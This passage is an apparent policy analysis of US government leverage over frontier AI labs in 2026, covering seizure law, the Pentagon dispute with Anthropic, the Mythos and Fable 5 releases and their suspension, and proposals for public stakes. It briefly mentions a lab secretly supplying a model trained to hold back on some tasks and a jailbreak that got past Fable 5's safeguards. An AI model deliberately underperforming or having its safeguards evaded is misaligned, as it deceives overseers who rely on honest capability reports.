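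Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would have been harder to justify. The same rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a Claude without its trained refusals would arguably be a new product. Officials would have struggled to specify that product, since nobody can predict exactly how a change in training will alter a model's behavior. Some commentators also argue that making a company train different values into its model would raise First Amendment problems. The threat is still serious, because a company facing such an order has to decide whether to obey before any court rules, and it risks prosecution if it guesses wrong.

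Another of these rules gives a lab a small legal reason to keep a model to itself. A supplier may generally refuse a priority order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This exception might cover a model that only the lab's own researchers use, but not one that any business can rent. The Commerce Department can override the exception, and officials could argue that the unreleased model is only a newer version of one already on sale. The exception also does not protect a lab from the government's power to demand information, so it gives the lab a reason to withhold a model from sale but not to lie about it.

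### The limit on seizure

*Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main precedent on whether a president can seize a company without approval from Congress. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The DPA still contained a seizure power, but the government considered the law's procedure too slow, so Truman relied on his own authority as president and commander in chief.

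The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize businesses to settle labor disputes. Later judges have relied even more on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he defies its wishes. A president who seized a lab today without a new law would be in a weak position, since Congress let the seizure power in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953.

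*Youngstown* would protect an AI lab less well than it protected the steel mills. Truman held the mills for about eight weeks before he lost in court, and the owners got back everything they had owned. Officials who held a lab for eight weeks could copy the model weights and learn how the researchers had trained them, and a court could not reliably undo that. The precedent also offers little protection against lesser measures that Congress has authorized, and the Pentagon won in Washington because it could cite a statute.

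### Whether coercion would ruin the lab

Even if the law allowed a seizure, it might fail because the staff would leave. A former technical employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard makes this case in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay prompted by the dispute. Its premise is that a lab's value lies mostly in what its researchers know and how fast they work together. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements, so they can easily leave.

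The essay describes a hypothetical in which the government gradually takes control of Anthropic. Officials get an existing model without contractual limits, then the newest one. When the new model itself refuses some requests, they force the company to retrain it. The researchers work more slowly, and a few senior ones leave. Investors notice the political risk, so the lab has trouble raising money for computing capacity it has already promised to buy. The government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work, which slow it down further. Customers and staff gradually leave, and officials end up controlling a lab that has fallen behind its competitors.

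The events of 2026 tested part of this argument. The government never forced Anthropic to retrain Claude, so the dispute is little evidence of whether its researchers would have quit. It did create political risk, and Anthropic gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Yet Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store within days, and by August the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A lab that resists in public can apparently gain customers and goodwill that it would not gain by giving in, so the financial spiral is at least less automatic than it appears in the essay.

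Earlier takeovers also suggest that staff don't always leave. AT&T's managers stayed in 1918, and physicists worked for the Army on the atomic bomb. Most of them accepted the purpose of the war. A government might keep most of a lab's researchers if it took over during a real emergency, but it might not if it took over to win a dispute about surveillance.

The argument also assumes that officials want the lab to keep improving. If they seized it to stop dangerous research, they would not mind if it slowed down. If they had several other suppliers, they might accept the ruin of one lab as a warning to the rest. Fortune reported that Hegseth wrote in June that his department had thrown Anthropic out "forever", and that "every passing day" showed he had been right. Losing Claude may have hurt the military, but he did not sound worried about damaging something valuable.

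His attitude matters because the argument makes a seizure less likely only if officials believe it before they act. They have trouble judging it because, as jhallard points out, the government can measure benchmark scores and compliance, but not how quickly a lab turns ideas into better models or which employees it could not replace. Officials might notice the damage from a seizure only when the next model disappointed them. To convince them in advance, a lab would have to show them more about how it works, so secrecy is a poor strategy for a lab that relies on this protection.

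The essay raises an important exception. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and the protection they get from their staff would weaken as they succeeded. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one run by 15 executives with largely automated research looks much more like an ordinary defense contractor, which the government has long experience of pressuring. A lab that had automated most of its research would therefore have a good reason to conceal this, because officials who learned of it would know that a takeover could now work.

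### What other labs could infer

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over a model that officials already knew well, so it provides no direct evidence of how the government would treat a lab that revealed a surprising capability or was caught hiding one. Executives at other labs could still draw lessons from the dispute, possibly opposite ones.

Another lab might respond to the dispute by showing the state less. It could sell the military an older model and keep its best model for itself, so that officials never come to depend on that model as they did on Claude. The lab would give up some income, but the Pentagon capped its 2025 contracts at $200 million, which may be less than Anthropic stood to lose from the designation.

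The Washington ruling makes this strategy risky if it involves deception. The judges upheld the exclusion largely because officials could not be sure that Claude would do what they asked, even though Anthropic had announced its limits openly. A lab that secretly supplied a weakened model, or one trained to hold back on some tasks, would come close to the manipulation the statute describes and would give officials a much stronger case for exclusion. Openly declining to sell the best model is safer, although the contracts signed in 2025 require the labs to brief the Pentagon on what is coming next.

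A lab can also conceal capability more subtly, by understating how reliable its model is. Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons partly by saying that Claude could not yet do such work safely or reliably. Nothing suggests this was untrue, and it would be surprising if any current model could be trusted to choose human targets. But a lab that dislikes a military use has a motive to say its model isn't ready for it. As models improve, that argument will get weaker, and the lab will have to either admit this or start understating its model's reliability. A lab can avoid this problem by objecting to the use on principle.

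The other lesson is to comply sooner. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, got a contract and was not designated a supply-chain risk. It says it kept the same two limits by building them into its models. The decision led to a boycott campaign and open criticism from some of its employees. OpenAI's position also depends on the Pentagon continuing to accept those limits. Under the Washington ruling, restrictions trained into a model can count toward a supply-chain risk designation, so if a later defense secretary objected to OpenAI's safeguards, the company could end up in the same position as Anthropic in February.

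The dispute supports early compliance, or at least settling the limits before the military relies on a model, more than it supports hiding capability. Agreeing on limits early would have addressed what the two sides fought over, whereas hiding a capability would not have. The dispute also affects both sides of the earlier decision rule. A government that threatens a lab over contract terms looks more likely to attempt a takeover, which makes hiding more attractive, but it also looks more likely to punish deception severely, which makes discovery worse for the lab. A lab that thinks the first effect is larger has some reason to hide, but it can also reduce the risk of a takeover by conceding terms, which avoids the risk of being caught hiding a capability.

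## Claude Mythos, Fable 5 and the government's say over releases

Less than six weeks after Defense Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the company announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Anthropic told officials about the model even though it had more reason than any other lab to expect hostile treatment from them. In June the government made Anthropic take a version of the model off the market.

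### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed the OpenBSD, video software and Linux flaws by the time Anthropic described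 them.

The largest improvement was in writing exploits, code that turns a flaw into a working attack. Anthropic tested this on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Its best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a standard cybersecurity benchmark. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* reports scores of 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic published both results, but a lab that wanted to play down its model could have published only the CyberGym result, which was accurate and looked like ordinary progress.

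Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. The aim was to let them fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The program later grew from roughly 50 organizations to 200, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

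### Who knew before the public

Senior US officials heard about Mythos before the public did. On March 29, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning them that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that the company also briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the standards agency that houses CAISI. Around the time of the launch, the Treasury called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger, RTÉ reported.

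But a briefing did not guarantee access. CISA had to wait until June to receive the model, according to Defense One (2026). The intelligence agencies already had it by then. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

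People outside the United States learned less. Anthropic warned operators of critical infrastructure about AI-powered attacks during a visit to Australia in early April but did not mention that Mythos was about to arrive, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat*. Anthropic disclosed the model selectively, telling American officials and a few large American companies first. Many of the partners had been using it for several weeks by April 7, so some companies may have known about it as early as the officials did. Still, Anthropic sought out senior officials before the launch, which a lab hiding its progress from the state would not have done.

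### Warning or advertisement

An announcement that a model can break into nearly any computer gives defenders a reason to fix their software. It is also a very strong sales pitch to customers who buy security tools, so its wording can't show whether Anthropic meant it as a warning or an advertisement. It is more useful to look at what the company gave up and whether its statements were true.

Anthropic gave up open sales of its best model for two months and paid for some of the repair work. In May its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the model's ability to build complete attacks from separate flaws had concerned them most, and that this was a primary reason for the limited release. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, published *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds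 necessary to me* (2026) on the day of the announcement. The NSA's use of the model is stronger evidence, because the agency knows a great deal about hacking and had a political reason to avoid Anthropic.

But the announcement also served Anthropic's commercial interests. It listed the prices partners would pay once their free credits ran out, so the credits worked partly as a trial offer. It also offered help to the federal government, which had just banned Anthropic's products. According to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), officials were negotiating for access nine days later, and some who disliked Anthropic's politics thought its tools were the best available for national security. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) reports that by June Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed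 to go public.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightened people to get rules that would favor it over competitors. He said this six months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the remark is evidence of the company's reputation in the White House but not of anything about the model. Critics who call the announcement marketing are right that Anthropic gained from it, but the flaws that maintainers had to fix make it much harder to argue that the company exaggerated. The announcement was probably both a warning and an advertisement, and for either purpose Anthropic wanted officials to take the model seriously.

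### The June executive order

A&O Shearman believes that Mythos and a similar OpenAI system, GPT-5.5-Cyber, changed the administration's approach to AI. Anthropic later said it had worked closely with officials while they developed the approach in the executive order of June 2. The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well models can hack, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under this framework, a lab can ask whether a model still in development would qualify as covered, give the government up to 30 days of confidential access, and choose with officials which trusted partners get the model next. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, so the public may wait longer.

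Only hacking ability counts toward the order's threshold. The order would not cover a model just because it could design a dangerous biological virus or do AI research by itself, though The Cairo Review lists both abilities among those that might push Washington toward a takeover. A lab could therefore comply fully without telling officials about either ability.

The order also gives labs only limited protection against mandatory licensing. It says that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, which leaves the government free to use other laws. Another clause says the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a lab could not rely on the order alone to sue if officials held back its model.

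Taking part also has drawbacks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government to respond, and that labs can do little to challenge a decision based on classified records. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that participants may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. It also warns that storing sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems could attract hackers. That risk would matter to a lab whose main worry is theft by China.

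CAISI's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not require it to tell the public what it found, according to the Congressional Research Service. By June 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to give the government access, Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported. The White House was pressing Meta to join them, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026). Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), notes that CAISI's tests cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking, so they could reveal dangers that the order does not address. But the agency that houses CAISI has only an advisory role under the order, so labs used to dealing with civilian scientists now also had to satisfy the NSA, whose standards they might not be allowed to see.

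### How Fable 5 went off the market

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which went only to trusted partners, but with much stronger safeguards. These included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

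Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told the company about it. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, saying he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reported.

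On June 12 the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. According to Herrera and Nolan, this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. Axios' *Scoop: Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported that customers' automated work stopped partway through and that companies rushed to replace Fable with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

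The letter's legal argument relied on export control law, not the order of June 2. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department can apply such a rule by telling one company that it needs a license, without publishing anything.

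In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It described the jailbreak as narrow and argued that if every lab had to withdraw models over flaws of this kind, nearly all new releases would stop. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set by law.

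Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington and trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

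By then Anthropic had promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing capacity for official testing. OpenAI had also yielded to the government, without receiving such a letter. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

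### What the two sides still dispute

Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. In Anthropic's account, it led Fable 5 to identify several flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. All eight other models the company tested, including a small Claude model and a Chinese model, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions ordinary defenders ask. Officials maintained that the technique unlocked dangerous capabilities.

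Anthropic has the better evidence on this narrow point, because it named the models it tested and the government published no comparable analysis. But Anthropic was also defending its own product. It also says that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks, so officials could reasonably worry about the next jailbreak even if this one was minor.

The accounts of June 12 also conflict. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that officials reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. An official told Axios that the two sides had already talked for hours that morning. These accounts could all be partly true, since officials may have taken an argument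 that the jailbreak was minor as a refusal.

The government's reasons for acting so forcefully are even less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that CAISI does such evaluations. Yet according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have thought the safeguards were good but the underlying model was still too dangerous, but neither side has explained the apparent discrepancy.

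Trust had also been declining before Amazon called. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's report gave officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

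Lawyers doubt that the letter was legal. Mayer Brown notes that three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, did not treat remote use of software as an export. It also notes that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the letter also did not specify which controlled items the models would help produce. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government lifted the controls so soon that the courts may never decide the question.

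### What other labs would learn from it

Anthropic told the government more about its models' hacking capabilities than the law required, and it got a say in the rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all commented on a draft of the framework by the time the White House completed it in August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of companies attended a briefing on the framework, and that smaller labs feared the rules would entrench the largest ones. But OpenAI and Google got the same chance to comment as Anthropic without having a model pulled from the market. Being the most open lab seems to have brought Anthropic little extra influence over the final rules, although it may have helped the company recover from its fight with the Pentagon.

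It is partly true that the government punished Anthropic for its candor, because Anthropic's own description of Mythos taught officials to fear it. One official told Axios that the administration did not see other companies' models as threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. A lab whose next model is close to that bar therefore has a reason to describe it as slightly less capable than it is. But the threshold is classified, and a lab that doesn't know where it is can't easily aim just below it.

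However, officials acted after a public release, two months after Anthropic had announced what the model could do, and the information that prompted them came from an investor and several other companies. If Anthropic had said nothing in April and put Fable 5 on sale in June, outside testers would soon have discovered its capabilities, and officials would have been surprised as well as alarmed. The *Post*'s account of the partner list also suggests that secrecy would have hurt Anthropic, because learning late that the list had grown damaged officials' trust. To avoid the restriction by hiding the model's capabilities, Anthropic would have had to keep the model for its own staff and give up the sales.

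The suspension alone cost too little to justify hiding capability. At the earlier example's invented rate of $2 billion for 30 days, 18 days off the market would cost $1.2 billion, while hiding would cost $25 billion. The comparison leaves out the damage from stopping customers' work without warning. It also assumes that the lab knows how long a restriction will last, and in mid-June Anthropic did not. Herrera and Nolan described the controls as an existential threat to a company preparing to list its shares. Uncertainty about how long a restriction will last encourages hiding more than a fixed 30-day delay would, because a lab can plan around a fixed delay.

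Confidential access reduces some of the drawbacks of telling the government about a model's capabilities, partly because a lab can fix problems before customers are using the model. But the order's nondisclosure terms don't limit what officials may do with what they learn. Anthropic had let the government help test Fable 5's safeguards for weeks and had announced the launch date in advance, but neither step protected it. A law that set deadlines, published standards and allowed appeals would make disclosure safer, and Anthropic has asked for such a law.

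For now officials rely more on threats. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they don't follow the voluntary path. This makes it riskier to release a powerful model without warning the government, so labs will probably show officials any model they intend to sell. The threat gives labs much less reason to disclose a model they never plan to release, since the order's 30-day window depends on a planned release to partners.

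The export controls may give labs a new reason to keep such a model secret. Lutnick's letter covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who had to wait two weeks for an exemption that applied only to Mythos 5. At a lab with many foreign researchers, a similar letter about an unreleased model could halt much of the work. A lab using its best model to build the next one would lose more from such a halt than from 18 days of missed sales.

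## Offers and demands for government ownership stakes

In June 2026, while officials were restricting Anthropic's models, President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders both proposed that the public own part of the AI industry. OpenAI had already offered to give away some of its shares. A company that fears the state seems unlikely to invite it to become a shareholder, unless the company hopes that giving up a small stake will keep the state from taking a larger one.

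### The proposals of 2026

Sam Altman first pitched public ownership to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to INDmoney's *OpenAI IPO vs Anthropic IPO*. In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper proposing a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and distribute the returns to American households. OpenAI would start the fund by donating shares, which would carry no votes or board seats.

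On June 5 Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Five days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Senator Sanders had just called for the public to own half of the large AI companies. Alex Karp had warned in March that the left and the right would agree on nationalizing the industry, and by June they had begun to agree on partial public ownership.

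In early July the *Financial Times* reported that Altman was floating an offer of a 5% stake. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, describes it as a plan for every leading AI company to give that share to a US fund. Altman had a reason to include his competitors, since only OpenAI's shareholders would bear the cost if it gave 5% alone. If every company did the same, their relative positions would change little.

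Anthropic's position is less clear. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported in June that the company was "sitting it out". But the R Street Institute cites reports that senior officials had held preliminary talks with both OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Anthropic may have listened to officials without supporting OpenAI's fund.

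| Proposal | Share | How the public would get it | What the law would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund, April 2026 | 5%, as reported in July | OpenAI donates passive shares | The company's consent |
| Altman's wider version, July 2026 | 5% of each leading lab | Each lab donates shares | Every lab's consent, or a law to compel those that refuse |
| Trump's "partnership", June 2026 | Not fixed | Talks with the companies | Consent, or an act of Congress and compensation |
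| Senator Sanders's claim, June 2026 | 50% of each large AI company | Presumably by compulsion | An act of Congress, and compensation unless courts accepted it as a tax |

Even if the stake were donated, the president could not distribute the fund's earnings to households without an act of Congress, because the Constitution forbids spending money from the Treasury without an appropriation.

No frontier lab is publicly known to have given the government shares by early December 2026. The AI sovereign wealth fund was still only an idea in the fall, when *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) discussed whether to create it. The accord that company leaders signed with Trump in September dealt with audits and internal controls, and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public reserved no class of stock for the government.

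### Intel and U.S. Steel

Supporters of a stake can point to Intel. In August 2025 the government took roughly 10% of the chipmaker in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants. It had already promised Intel the grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidizing chip factories, but had not yet paid them. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to receive anyway. The stake was passive and came without a board seat.

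OpenAI would get no money for its donated shares, but the Intel deal is still a warning to labs that officials can obtain shares without seizing them. A company waiting for a grant, a permit or an export license risks losing it if it refuses to give up shares. The labs have asked the federal government for several of these.

The government can control some of a company's decisions without owning much of it. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, also in 2025, the Trump administration obtained a golden share that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad.

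### What 5% is worth

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from its March 2026 funding round, according to a CNBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). A 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $48 billion at the $965 billion valuation reported in June, and $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion it was aiming for in November. Senator Sanders wants half of OpenAI, which would be worth $426 billion.

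These sums are large for the companies but would amount to little per person. If the fund sold everything at once, $42.6 billion divided among about 340 million Americans would be roughly $125 each, though Trump said the public would become "very rich". If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% a year, each person would get about $5 annually. The shares could also fall in value, and OpenAI has no record of paying dividends.

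The same percentage would also cost some owners much more than others. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and xAI is part of SpaceX, so a 5% stake in either parent company would include part of a search or rocket business. A 5% stake in the AI division alone would avoid that, but someone would have to value the division.

### A small stake as insurance

Kalash's idea of a small public stake as "political insurance" can be tested with a short calculation. Suppose that a lab's owners fear Congress will take half the company without paying. Let p be the chance of this if they give nothing, and r the chance after they have given 5%. Suppose also that the 5% would count toward the half. Giving the shares is worthwhile when

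p × 50% > 5% + r × 45%.

The left side is the share of the company the owners expect to lose if they give nothing. The right side is the certain loss of 5% plus the expected loss from the remaining 45%. If p is 20%, the gift leaves the owners better off only if it lowers the risk below about 11%. If p is 10%, they can at best break even, and only if the gift eliminates the risk. If p is below 10%, they lose by making the gift.

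The insurance is therefore expensive unless the danger is already serious. It looks like an even worse deal if the government would have to compensate the owners, because they would then lose less in a forced sale. Some owners might still want it for other reasons. Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. A stake that protected a lab from all three would be worth more than one that only made confiscation less likely. It would also be worth more if investors read it as official backing, as Sebastian Mallaby argues they would in OpenAI's case.

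A 5% stake would give officials little financial reason to protect a lab. A rule that cost OpenAI's owners $10 billion would cost the public fund only $500 million, which is too little to influence a president who thinks the rule is popular. Any protection the stake offered would be mainly political, since the company could tell voters that they already share in its success.

A voluntary stake could also make a larger one easier to demand. Once the government owns 5%, the debate shifts from whether the public should own part of an AI company to how much it should own, and Senator Sanders has already named a higher figure. A later administration could ask for votes as well as shares. Techdirt's Mike Masnick interprets the 5% offer as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the companies. If he is right, agreeing to it would show that pressure works, and officials could demand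 more.

The timing of OpenAI's proposal complicates that interpretation. If Altman pitched public ownership in early 2025, that was more than a year before Trump and Senator Sanders made it a popular cause. He may have foreseen the backlash or wanted government support for his spending plans. The reported 5% offer of July 2026 is easier to explain as a response to political pressure, which is how CNBC described it.

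In either case, OpenAI approached officials and told them how valuable it expected to become. A lab can offer shares instead of hiding its capabilities. Trying to do both would be an odd risk, because the government might feel cheated as a shareholder as well as a regulator.

### The arguments for public ownership

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) want the government to step in if the labs go bankrupt. They argue that a useful service can still be a bad investment. A frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, while competitors give away models that are nearly as good. If investors concluded that the labs could never earn a return, people would lose products they rely on. Under their plan, national laboratories would develop new models, and public utilities would run the data centers. Researchers would earn civil service pay, and neither executives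 nor investors would get a generous payout.

This is a reasonable plan for a bankruptcy, partly because a failed company is cheap to buy. But if free models are only a few months behind, which is part of the plan's diagnosis, the public could use those and let the labs fail. Bankruptcy also looked less likely at Anthropic by the fall. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand, though its commitments to buy computing power were about six times that.

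Ackerman would not wait for a bankruptcy. He argues that a few executives control a technology that their own employees call a threat to everyone, and that this is a question of sovereignty. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also cites a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress, which by his reading would let regulators block a model only above a threshold of 50 people killed or badly hurt, or $1 billion in damage. He also expects AI to destroy white-collar jobs.

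The best argument for public ownership is the one about sovereignty. If a product might kill everyone, it is hard to defend leaving decisions about it to the people who profit from it. Ackerman's method is much weaker. The Defense Production Act, his proposed "lever of victory", no longer allows seizures, and the Constitution requires compensation. His argument also shows only that the companies should not decide alone. A licensing law could take the decision away from them without making the government the owner of a dangerous product.

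### The argument against it

Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute's critique, opposes small stakes as well as full ownership. He argues that an economy discovers which ideas work through competition, as companies try different approaches and customers choose between them. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies to support and which technical methods to pursue, and politics would affect both choices. Thierer also worries about free speech when officials control a technology that people use to get information. He would rather use broad taxes and general regulations to address the problems that supporters of public ownership raise.

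Thierer is persuasive about Senator Sanders's proposed 50% stake, which would give the government a strong interest in today's companies succeeding over new ones. He is less persuasive about a passive 5% stake, since a fund without votes would make few technical decisions. Still, a tax would be a better way to share profits, because it would raise money from the whole industry without requiring anyone to value a lab or trust the government to stay passive. A tax would do nothing about a dangerous model, and Thierer's confidence in competition is least convincing on that danger, because competition gives each lab a reason to release its model before the others do.

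### Which arguments give a lab reason to hide

Hiding what a lab's models can do would not weaken most of these arguments. Schneier and Sanders base theirs on financial failure, which a lab can best avoid by selling its strongest model. Trump and Senator Sanders talked mainly about sharing wealth. Lichtenberg also describes growing anger among Trump's supporters about jobs and the power of a few technologists. A lab worried about those complaints might play down its profits, as the oil companies did in 1990, or stop boasting about replacing workers. Hiding a model would not help much, because an unreleased model earns no direct profit and replaces few workers outside the lab.

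Danger is a different reason for taking over a lab, because officials who act on it must believe that the lab's technology is powerful. This applies to part of Ackerman's case and to the proposals for a national project. But secrecy would not satisfy Ackerman either, since he complains that outsiders cannot see into the labs and have to wonder whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. A lab caught hiding a dangerous model would be strong evidence for his complaint.

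### Whether alarming talk invites a takeover

In June 2026 the Trump adviser David Sacks argued that labs that compare AI to nuclear weapons are inviting nationalization. Americans don't let private companies own nuclear weapons, so an executive who says that AI is similar has given the government a reason to take it. By this reasoning, a lab would be safer keeping quiet than making alarming claims about AI.

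The history of the debate gives Sacks some support. Thierer writes that calls for nationalization followed the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and returned after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release. The ChatGPT example supports Sacks less than the Mythos one, because OpenAI had not presented its chatbot as a weapon, and people became alarmed when they used it. Anthropic's warning about Mythos came at the same time as the new capability, so it is hard to know how much of the reaction the wording caused.

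Sacks also had an interest in quieter labs. He had already accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get favorable regulation, and the prospect of nationalization gave him another reason to tell it to stop. He could still be right, and an executive might take the warning more seriously because it came from someone close to the president. But his argument is about what labs say in public. A lab could follow his advice by no longer comparing AI to nuclear weapons and still show the National Security Agency everything it had built. It would hide capabilities from the agency only if it distrusted the agency too.

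The labs mostly kept warning about AI's dangers. On the day Trump first spoke about government stakes, Fortune published a report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had warned Congress that AI was making biological weapons too easy to create. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes that Anthropic published its plan to sell shares only weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

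This behavior is good evidence that the labs' leaders did not think the benefits of silence outweighed the drawbacks. Some of them probably believe the warnings and feel obliged to give them. They may also expect warnings to bring regulation they can accept, or think a government takeover is too unlikely to worry about. Each of these explanations makes concealment from the government less likely, even if the leaders have some fear of nationalization.

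### What Anthropic told its investors

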